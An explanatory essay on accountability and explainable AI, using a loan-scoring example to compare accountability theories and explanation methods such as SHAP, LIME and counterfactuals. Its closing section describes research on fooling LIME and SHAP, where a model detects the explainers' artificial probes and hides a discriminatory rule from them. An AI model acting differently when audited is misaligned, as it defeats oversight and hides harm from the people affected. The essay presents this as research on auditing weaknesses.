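# Explaining the unexpected behaviour and inner workings of AI applications for accountability

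## What has to be explained, and to whom

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide on loans, sort job applications, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. They may have to answer for the results, including unintended ones. To do so, they need to know why the system gave a particular output, and often how it works inside. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to find this out. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration have older ideas about what an explanation is for, and those ideas do not always match what the technical methods provide.

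In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were weakening accountability. She described four barriers to it: so many people contribute to a program that no one of them clearly caused the harm, errors are accepted as inevitable "bugs", people blame the machine, and the software industry claims ownership while disclaiming liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and concluded that machine learning had made all four harder to overcome.

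A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A bank uses a computer model to score loan applications and rejects someone who asked for €15,000.

### Accountability and its neighbours

The usual definition of accountability in writing on AI comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was writing about the European Union, and complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge that account, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the bank is the actor. The applicant, an ombudsman, a financial supervisor or a court can each be the forum, and the consequences range from a reversed decision to a fine.

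For Bovens, accountability requires the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, because without it the actor is merely providing information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish may still obtain redress. On this view, the applicant alone is a rather weak forum. Applicants can question a bank but cannot fine it, and their questions carry weight mainly because some other body can. Kun (2025) observes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that discussions of accountable AI concentrate on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out the debate that should follow before judgement. During that debate, the forum can find out that a fluent reply did not answer its question.

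Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that the software itself could be the actor. They argue that an AI system cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, but that people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", and repeat Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting. On Bovens's definition, Cooper and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a loan model has no obligation to anybody, and it is the bank that chose the model, put it to work and can withdraw it.

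Responsibility, unlike accountability, does not require an outsider. A person can examine her own conduct and hold herself responsible. But Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi write in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." They add that an actor can be accountable without being morally responsible. A bank that had good reason to trust a supplier's data may still have to answer for an error in the data.

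Cooper and colleagues distinguish the liable party, who compensates the victim, from the accountable party, who steps forward to answer. Under strict liability, a party must pay even without proof of fault, so a victim can receive money and never learn what happened. Usage is not settled, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability.

Accountability requires transparency, but transparency alone is not enough, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The bank could publish its model and still have no obligation to answer the applicant. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence" in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of applications built on language models.

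### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one for lending, engineers collect past loan applications and records of who repaid. A program runs each application through the function, compares the result with what happened, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the function predicts repayment fairly well, and it may do so for new applicants too.

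Nobody has written a rule such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments" into the model. If the model behaves as though it had one, the rule is somewhere in its numerical parameters, and an engineer who opens the file will see only numbers. Developers first train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, by the same procedure, but it has billions of parameters and learns to predict the next piece of text. They then train it further to act as an assistant.

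People still choose the data, the quantity to predict, the type of model and the measure used to pick the best version. Even trivial choices can matter. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment on tumour detection in which researchers changed only the order of the training examples and got surprisingly variable performance. Developers tend to attribute such variation to chance, although somebody decided that it was acceptable.

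The bank's model only produces a score. The credit department chooses the cut-off that turns the score into a refusal, and the decision may also depend on data from a credit bureau, a fixed rule about minimum income and a brief check by a clerk. The AI application consists of the model and all these other parts. In an application built on a language model, the other parts include written instructions to the model, documents it can search, filters on its output and other software it can operate.

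Different organisations control these parts. The provider develops or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it under its own authority, often without the evidence needed to explain a result. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers alter parameters and safety filters after release and deployers alter documents and instructions, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running the following week.

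### Unexpected behaviour

Behaviour is unexpected when an output or action departs from the specification, or from what the people responsible had reason to expect. This definition covers situations that call for quite different answers.

Sometimes there is a fault that somebody can find and repair. The credit bureau may have confused two people with the same name, a programmer may have treated monthly income as yearly, or the economy may have changed since the bank collected its training data, leaving the predictions out of date. Cooper and colleagues distrust the word "bug" for such faults because it lets developers blame bad luck for problems caused by negligence or by a poor match between the training data and the world.

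A correct result can be just as surprising. Suppose the model gives a high score to a self-employed applicant whom every loan officer would have turned away, and the applicant repays on time. People value AI partly for results like this; Lechterman's examples include an autonomous car that reaches its destination by a route its passengers never expected. But when the decision is made, nobody can tell such a result from a fault just by looking at it, which is one of the more practical reasons for wanting an explanation.

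Harm can also come from an application that does what its specification allows. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate, both in testing and in use. The developers can say that they expected six results in a hundred to be wrong, but they did not foresee which patients would get those results, and someone had decided that 94% was good enough. The bank's equivalent would be a specification that requires accurate predictions of repayment but does not limit how much the predictions can differ between districts. The model would then meet its target even while giving low scores to almost everyone in one district.

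People may well not question a harmful refusal that follows the specification, because it looks like every other refusal. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw on psychological research to show that people ask for explanations mainly when something seems abnormal to them.

### A single output and the inner workings

Mittelstadt and colleagues separate research on how a model functions internally from research on how it behaved in a given case and why. An output explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. An account of inner workings describes the computation by which the model turns inputs into outputs. A very simple model shows that someone can have an account of the inner workings without having an output explanation.

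Suppose the bank uses a simple scorecard. Everyone starts with 500 points, gains 2 for each year in their present job and loses 40 for each missed payment, and the bank lends to anyone with 480 or more. These inner workings are easy to understand. An applicant with five years in the job and no missed payments should have 510 points, but gets 430 and is refused. Studying the scorecard won't reveal why, because the error is in the input, which includes two missed payments by someone else with the same name.

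If the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network, a model made of layers of small calculating units, with many thousands of parameters, its staff can rerun the application with different figures. They might find that €4,000 more in yearly income would have got it approved. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have led to a different output. It is exact and the applicant can use it. But the staff still do not know how the network combines income with everything else, whether it uses postcode for other applicants, or whether the same rise would have helped someone older.

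Both sorts of explanation can be convincing and wrong. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a risk that an explainer will attribute a decision to an acceptable feature that is a proxy for a legally protected one, and so discourage the recipient from contesting the decision.

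An explanation can also be faithful only over a narrow range of inputs. A borrowed example about insects illustrates this. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will not change her mind if told it has three wings, since it has probably lost one, but she may decide it is a fly if told it has two. Any single figure for how much the wings mattered will misdescribe part of her reasoning. The same is true of a single figure for how much income mattered to a loan decision.

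A faithful explanation does not make a decision right. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, an actor has to justify its conduct as well as explain it. The explanation "The model marked you down because of your postcode" might be perfectly faithful and might also give the applicant grounds for a case against the bank.

### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of AI systems to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of machine learning. Each needs separate treatment because an explanation that reduces one may not reduce another.

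Companies keep models secret to protect their property or to stop people from gaming them, and no method of explanation can undo that decision. An output explanation partly avoids the problem, since the bank can tell the applicant about the €4,000 without publishing anything. A detailed account of inner workings generally requires access to the parameters, so the owner must first grant access to someone, even if only an auditor.

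Most people lack the skill to read code or statistics, so publishing more of either will not help them. A plain explanation of the application's output will. Explanations of its inner workings usually require more expertise to understand, so someone then has to translate them.

The scale and form of machine learning still make it hard to understand even when the company discloses everything and the reader is an expert. Burrell's example was a neural network that identifies handwritten digits without dividing the job into steps a person would recognise, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed oval. Output explanations do little to reduce this opacity, because they describe one case and not the rest of the system. Accounts of inner workings address it directly but have so far only partly succeeded.

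### Four questions about one loan

Bovens described the "problem of many eyes", in which an actor faces several forums that want different information, apply different criteria and may reach different judgements about the same conduct. Their questions about the refused €15,000, for example, can be very different.

The customer wants to know what to do differently next time and whether the bank treated them fairly. A good output explanation answers the first question in a sentence, but it cannot answer the second, which depends on how the bank treated other people. Local law determines how much explanation the customer can demand.

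The engineer asks whether the system is working as intended. Engineers are not strictly a forum, because they belong to the actor and their own manager may call them to account. To find any fault, the engineer needs the exact input, the version of the model and the rules that ran after the model. Some understanding of the inner workings helps a great deal in judging whether the fault will recur with other applicants.

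A regulator may treat the single refusal as little more than a sample. To check whether thousands of decisions comply with credit and equality law, its officials need results broken down by group, records of testing, and evidence that the clerk who reviews refusals sometimes overturns one. The standard they apply is comparatively clear. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because detailed rules and precedents govern the judgement.

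The board needs to know who at the bank approved this application, how many other customers it has affected, what a mistake would cost, and who has the authority to switch it off. Directors also need some account of how the model works, mainly to judge whether management understands what it is running. They are responsible for holding management to account and for answering to the regulator on the bank's behalf.

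An account that satisfies one of these people can therefore be useless to another. The €4,000 figure may satisfy the customer without helping the regulator understand the low-scoring district. Lechterman cites a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank was remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A lender could easily do the same by giving its directors a detailed file on the model and the applicant only a form letter.

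## Does accountability require explanation?

A bank could try to satisfy all four of these people without explaining anything. It could compensate the customer, show the regulator its test results and prove to the board that it had treated every application alike. The case for saying that this would not be enough runs as follows:

1. An accountable organisation must be able to answer questions about what its system does.
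2. Some of these questions ask why the system gave a particular output, and nobody can answer them from its average accuracy.
3. Others ask whether the system will do the same with new inputs, and answering them takes knowledge of how it works.
4. An accountable organisation therefore needs both output explanations and an account of the inner workings.

The argument is valid, or near enough, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

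### Paying without explaining

Strict liability casts doubt on the first premise. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) gives the example of American law on badly designed products. An injured customer can recover damages without an inquiry into how the manufacturer arrived at the design. The law makes the manufacturer responsible for inspection and testing because manufacturers have the money and expertise, and customers presumably do not.

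This means that if a delivery robot breaks someone's leg, the victim gets money without hiring an expert to study a neural network. A company that expects to pay for every broken leg also has a strong incentive to find the fault, perhaps stronger than a duty to write reports would create.

But the company will look for the cause only as long as looking costs less than paying for the harm, and it does not have to tell anyone what it finds. Another manufacturer using the same component may learn nothing. Nobody judges whether it was reasonable to put the robot on the pavement. The company has suffered a consequence, but Bovens's definition of accountability requires it to justify its conduct, which it has not done.

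Strict liability also depends on being able to recognise an injury without knowing the reason for it. A broken leg is an injury whatever caused it. But banks may lawfully refuse loans, so whether a refusal wrongs the applicant depends largely on the bank's reasons. She has a complaint if the bank refused her because of her ethnicity or somebody else's missed payments, but probably not if it refused her because of her income. Making banks pay for every refusal would be absurd, and limiting payment to wrongful refusals would require knowing why the bank refused.

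The law excuses some decision-makers from giving reasons. Nobody can compel an American jury to explain why it believed a witness, partly because public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong decisions. A bank cannot use this argument to avoid explaining its model's decisions since, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, software is not vulnerable to social pressure.

### Testing, auditing and keeping to the rules

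Defenders of testing think it is often a mistake to ask why a system produced a single output. If an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, passengers benefit more from that record than from an explanation of any one landing. Some discrimination is also visible only across many decisions. A bank might give a sensible reason each time it refuses a woman a loan and still approve more men than women with the same finances.

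An independent audit makes such evidence more credible. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that audits provide information but do not guarantee accountability, because a forum still has to understand the findings and act on them. An audit's value depends on the auditor's methods, independence and access. An auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can find patterns of error or bias, but may need its parameters to check, for instance, whether further training would undo a language model's safeguards.

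Even with audits and published rules, an applicant may still suspect that the bank did not use the announced rules on her. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose a remedy called procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. A system with this property uses the same policy for everyone and fixes the policy before anyone knows who the applicants will be. A checker can reproduce each decision from the policy and the inputs, and no interested party controls any random numbers involved.

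The bank could do much of this while keeping its model secret. In March it computes a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters derived from the model file, and gives it to the regulator. The string reveals nothing about the model. If a dispute arises in June, the bank shows the regulator the file, and the regulator can use the string to check that it is the one from March. Kroll and colleagues apply such methods to the lottery for American immigrant visas, where a losing applicant might wonder whether officials had repeated the draw until they liked the result.

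The lottery is an exception to the second premise. The only explanation for why an entrant lost is the number drawn, and no further explanation is needed because a lottery is justified by favouring no one. A bank cannot defend a refusal this way, because it claims to have based the decision on something about the applicant's finances.

For decisions of this sort, a system can perform well overall and still be wrong about one person. Suppose an audit finds that the bank's model is wrong in 3% of cases, equally often for men and women. Out of 10,000 applicants, 300 have received the wrong decision, and the audit cannot show whether a particular applicant is one of them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistical evidence cannot assign blame or innocence for a single decision.

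Procedural regularity would not help the applicant whose file contains a namesake's missed payments either. The bank could prove that it had put her file through the right scorecard and that the scorecard had produced 430 points. A bank that applied the same bad rule to everyone could also prove its regularity. Kroll and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they treat whether the rules are well justified as a separate problem.

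### When someone owes an explanation

Not every output necessarily deserves an explanation. A doctor who explained each diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions but experienced ones generally do not. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people expect an explanation when three conditions are met: the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect one. The reason might be a dubious input, different answers for two apparently identical applicants, or a decision-maker with something to gain. These conditions are matters of degree, so weaker suspicion can justify asking for an explanation if the injury is serious and someone could put it right, and strong suspicion can justify asking about a minor harm.

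The explanation need only let the recipient judge how far a given input influenced the result. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think engineers can usually find this out by varying the inputs, without following the computation inside the model, just as a court can question a witness without examining the witness's neurons. If that is right, existing legal demands for explanation support the second premise but give little support to the third.

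Requiring prior suspicion is awkward, though, because an applicant may have no reason to be suspicious until she hears why she was refused. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses an example. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs, took personality tests for them and was rejected every time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

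Behm complained on the basis of evidence, without ever receiving an explanation, but Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Behm's father had not been a lawyer. Most people with the same evidence would not have complained, because recognising an unfair criterion often takes expert knowledge of what it is supposed to measure and whether it does.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and get mistakes corrected. This ability matters most in institutions that have power over people's prospects and that people cannot realistically avoid. Such institutions owe people a general description of the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. They also owe people information about what usually causes the outcomes the rules reward, so that they can plan. They do not usually have to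 report the motives behind each decision.

An Australian example shows that explaining a system's general rules can be enough, even where one might expect people to need explanations of individual outputs. The government used software to look for overpaid welfare benefits, and the software assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. It wrongly sent debt notices to many claimants with seasonal or irregular work, who had no income in some fortnights. Once campaigners publicised the method, claimants could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own notices.

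Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation by what is at stake, and excludes trivial decisions. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to must not use an opaque procedure that prevents them from learning how to comply. When an institution distributes benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves applicants on an equal footing. People also need free expert help to use what they learn, and an explanation of why they lost a benefit cannot help them overturn the decision unless they can appeal.

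Other philosophers are more sceptical of a right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, although they grant that explanations can be valuable. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can yield the explanations that would justify such a right, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. The doubt about feasibility is serious, but a purely statistical assessment of outcomes still cannot identify which 300 applicants were wrongly treated.

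### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors routinely use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium for mood disorders for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. Experience and trials had shown that the drugs helped.

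London adds that a convincing theory can be worse than none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, and the investigators stopped the trial early. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones can be "a lethal prejudice".

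London proposes an alternative that resembles drug licensing. Regulators would limit each system to tasks on which it had been shown to be accurate. Developers would look for the conditions in which the system fails and compare it with existing care in prospective trials, which follow patients from the start. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every clinical tool that lacks an explanation. This distinction seems sensible because a doctor who uses an unexplained tool can still weigh its output against the other evidence and give the patient reasons for the treatment.

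The comparison with drugs also does not refute the second premise. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient that it has helped people with the same symptoms. But if a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of a model that predicts well, it gives her a reason to trust the model and no information about herself.

A case that London discusses at length is more troublesome for London's view. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was keeping them alive. Caruana's group chose a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the network was correct about deaths under existing practice, and that the mistake would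 be to use it for a different purpose, deciding who needs intensive care.

That is fair, but someone has to notice the difference. Checking the network against past records would not reveal a problem, because its predictions about asthmatic patients were right. If a hospital used the scores to keep those patients out of intensive care, it would remove the treatment that had made the predictions right. A prospective trial would probably expose the problem, but with some harm to the patients in it, whereas seeing how asthma affects the model's scores exposes it before anyone is hurt.

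### The opacity of people

Banks employ loan officers even though nobody can inspect their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Human decision-makers often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Even judges, who must give reasons for their decisions, seem about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors.

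People generally explain themselves by mentioning a few beliefs and desires. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. That would satisfy anyone who asked why, and a description of billions of neurons would not help. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation of algorithmic decisions but want explanations of the same kind, such as a statement of which factors counted and how much. They object to demands like that of a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that some uses of deep neural networks with a substantial impact on people's lives might have to wait until the networks could be fully explained. Such a rule could keep the best systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

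Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that people and AI systems are both opaque, but in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Hill argues that prejudiced people will stay prejudiced in predictable ways, while a model may produce a new form of discrimination and a new way of concealing it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain situations.

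Hill also describes the hidden processes of human minds as relatively safe, which somewhat overstates their safety. The point about uniformity is more persuasive and is directly relevant to whether an error will recur. If a loan officer misjudges a self-employed applicant, her manager can reasonably guess which of her other files to check, but has no such intuition about a neural network.

Even so, Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and people had watched it long enough to find it predictable. Long experience could then replace knowledge of its inner workings. Few organisations will have that much experience of a model before its provider changes it.

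### The right decision for an irrelevant reason

Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. Suppose the patient had an undetected heart condition, and the operation would have killed him. The surgeon made the right decision, but only by luck. At the bank, a model might likewise refuse an applicant who would have defaulted, but do so because she filled in the form in capital letters.

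Only an output explanation would reveal that the bank refused the applicant because she wrote in capitals. A sensible rule would also have refused her, so she has no injury to compensate. An accuracy audit would count the refusal as correct, and the bank could prove that it treats everyone who writes in capitals the same way.

The applicant may have little to complain about in the result, but the reason for a correct decision is still worth knowing, mainly because the same reason will affect other decisions. The next person to write in capitals may be able to repay a loan, and the surgeon's next patient may need the operation.

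Capital letters might predict default in new data as well as in the training data. London cites a hospital model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission, and points out that knowing this does not reveal how the test result relates to the cause of readmission. Testing on new data can show whether an association is lasting or an accident of the training data, but not whether the bank should hold it against anyone. To defend doing so, the bank has to know that the model uses capitals and give a good reason for lending on that basis. This is why Vredenburgh asks for the reasons behind a rule as well as the rule itself.

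### Where the argument holds

The first premise, that an accountable organisation must be able to answer questions, still holds. But strict liability may help the victim of an accident more than any explanation would, and a legislature can impose both strict liability and a duty to explain.

The second premise, about questions that can't be answered by citing average accuracy, holds when an organisation justifies a decision by facts about the person concerned and the decision matters enough to contest. Credit, welfare and dismissal from a job are clear cases. The premise fails for lotteries, which don't depend on such facts, and there is little need to apply it to film recommendations, which are rarely important enough to contest.

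The third premise is too strong. For a narrow task with plenty of test cases, such as reading one type of medical scan, good trials can show that a system will keep working on similar patients, so a hospital can answer for using it without knowing how it works. People need some knowledge of how a system works when its inputs go beyond what anyone has tested, when using it changes the facts it predicts, or when waiting for failures would do too much harm. How much they need varies greatly. The Australian claimants needed only to understand a simple calculation, but a company that gives a language-model agent unfamiliar tasks every day will need to know far more, because past tests cover so little of what the agent will do.

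## Explaining a single output

A bank's staff can rerun a refused application with different figures even if they cannot follow the model's calculations. Two main methods turn such trials into an explanation. Feature attribution divides the score among the model's inputs, or features, as positive and negative contributions. Counterfactual explanation, which produced the €4,000 figure for the refused applicant, looks for a change that would have reversed the decision.

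Both are easiest to follow with a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a bank calculates

$$\text{score} = 50 - 20m - 10s - 10ms$$

where *m* is 1 for an applicant who has missed a payment and 0 for anyone else, and *s* is 1 for an applicant with a short credit history and 0 for anyone else. Approval needs 35 points. The last term takes off another 10 points only when an applicant has both problems.

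| Missed payment | Short history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 40 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 30 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | Refuse |

An applicant with a missed payment and a short history scores 10, and the bank turns her down.

### Dividing up a score

She scores 40 points lower than an applicant with neither problem. The missed payment alone accounts for 20 of those points, and the short history alone for 10. The other 10 come from the combination, so it is unclear which feature to attribute them to.

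The usual answer comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to share a team's winnings among players who may be worth more together than apart. The players join the team one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to machine learning, with features as the players, and named their method SHAP.

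Two features can be added in two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the score by 20 points (50 to 30), and the short history then lowers it by another 20 (30 to 10). If the short history comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points (50 to 40), and the missed payment then lowers it by 30 (40 to 10). On average, the missed payment lowers the score by 25 points and the short history by 15. Their contributions are therefore −25 and −15, which add up to the full −40.

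For feature *j* in a model with *d* features, the formula is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the set of all features and *J* is any group of them that leaves out *j*. *v(J)* is the model's score when the features in *J* have the applicant's values and the rest have a reference applicant's values. The square bracket is the change in score when *j* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which the members of *J* come first and *j* comes next, which is a half when there are only two features.

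With 20 features, a program would have to score over a million combinations, so for most models it scores only a random sample. Running the program again can produce a different list of important features for the same applicant. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) counts such instability among the causes of bad explanations.

If the missed payment disappeared from her record, the applicant would gain 30 points, going from 10 to 40. This is more than its contribution of −25 suggests, because the combined penalty would disappear too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that published papers have mistaken a feature's contribution for the effect of removing it.

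### Compared with whom?

The figures −25 and −15 account for the difference between her score of 10 and the 50 that an applicant with neither problem scores. The bank could also compare her with an applicant who has only a missed payment and scores 30. Both have missed a payment, so it contributes 0 to the difference, and the short history contributes −20. A refusal letter based on this comparison would give the short history as the only reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

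SHAP usually averages over a sample of people. If half the sample had neither problem and the other half had only a missed payment, the missed payment would contribute −12.5 and the short history −17.5, so the short history would become the main reason.

All these figures are correct, but they are not equally useful. The bank also refuses applicants who have only a missed payment, so comparing her with one of them explains why one refused applicant scored lower than another. Someone who asks why the bank refused her presumably wants a comparison with people it approved. The missed payment contributes −25 and the short history −15 when she is compared with an applicant who has neither problem. The contributions are −30 and 0 when she is compared with one who has only a short history. The missed payment is the main reason in both comparisons.

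Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference acceptable, provided that analysts state which reference they used and don't present the result as the only possible one. Analysts also have to decide how to handle a feature they leave out. If they replace a young applicant's credit history with someone else's and keep her age, they may create a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit. They could instead fill in a history typical of 20-year-olds, but this generally gives different Shapley values unless the features are independent. A report of "the Shapley value of income" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the analyst handled absent features.

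### Finding the smallest change

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. If *x* is the application, *v* a change to it and *c* the resulting decision, the search is for

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+v) \neq c(x)$$

or, in words, the smallest change that alters the decision. For the applicant with 10 points, a program can try the single changes first. Removing the missed payment gives 40 and approval. Removing the short history gives 30 and another refusal. Removing both would also work, but it is a larger change. The explanation is that the bank would have approved her without the missed payment.

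When the reference was an applicant with only a missed payment, the attribution gave the missed payment a contribution of zero, even though removing it reverses the decision. It gave the short history a contribution of −20, but removing that does not change the decision. Both explanations are true, but the attribution accounts for the difference from the reference applicant, while the other explanation identifies a change that would reverse the decision.

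Several counterfactuals can also be true at once. If approval needed only 30 points, either change alone would be enough. Real applications have many more features, and somebody has to choose a scale for the program to compare the size of different changes, such as €4,000 more income and two more years in the same job.

The choice of which counterfactual to give leaves room for abuse. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for much less. The lender does not tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man.

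Martens and colleagues also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" A counterfactual answers only the first question. The applicant may be able to repay the loan even though the system denied them credit.

### Different methods, different answers

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is another popular attribution method. It makes many altered copies of an application, scores them with the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results as a local approximation, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If nearly all the weight falls on the applicant and the two versions of her application with only one of her problems, the formula gives −30 for the missed payment and −20 for the short history. It fits those three scores exactly but predicts 60 for someone with neither problem,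 to whom the model gives 50.

In the early 2020s, researchers began to measure how often such methods conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting results. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

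Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One of the models was a neural network trained on data about American defendants whom a program called COMPAS had rated as high or low risks for reoffending. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German loan dataset, which has 20 features instead of seven, and more still on a model that sorted news sentences by topic. For that model, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

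The researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 academics and practitioners and asked why they preferred one over another. About a third of the reasons given were that the explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Intuition is a poor test for investigating unexpected behaviour, since the explanation investigators need may well surprise them. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way of resolving them.

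Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct often makes little sense, because the methods calculate different things. In their example, a model's output is 1 − e^(−5x) and the input is x = 1. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.034, so a method based only on the slope gives x little importance. But raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993.

The earlier experiments partly support this view. Krishna and colleagues found that some slope-based methods consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the rest, as one would expect if the two groups measured different quantities.

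A single method can also give different answers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of a fixed model when a numerical feature is either exact or grouped into bands. A bank, for example, might record credit history in months or only as "two to five years". The grouping changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases it substantially changed the SHAP contributions without changing the prediction. The contributions changed in size, but the most important feature usually stayed the same. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the feature ranking more than the grouping did.

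*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP explanations can also differ between types of model, even when the models make the same predictions. Faithful explanations should differ if the models reach the same result in different ways, so this isn't necessarily a defect. But it means a bank's choice of model can affect the reason it gives an applicant, even if it doesn't affect the decision.

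Retraining can have a similar effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider two closely related features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Two equally good models may rely on them to different degrees because of chance events in training. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features by overall importance can match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined.

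Their remedy is to average the importance scores of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves some features tied. Averaging makes sense for describing what models trained on the data generally rely on, but it is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because only one of the models produced it.

### Hiding discrimination

A lender could also build a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial applications, which often look unlike anything a real person would submit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They made classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, and trained a second program to recognise artificial cases. The combined system applied the discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the cases it identified as artificial.

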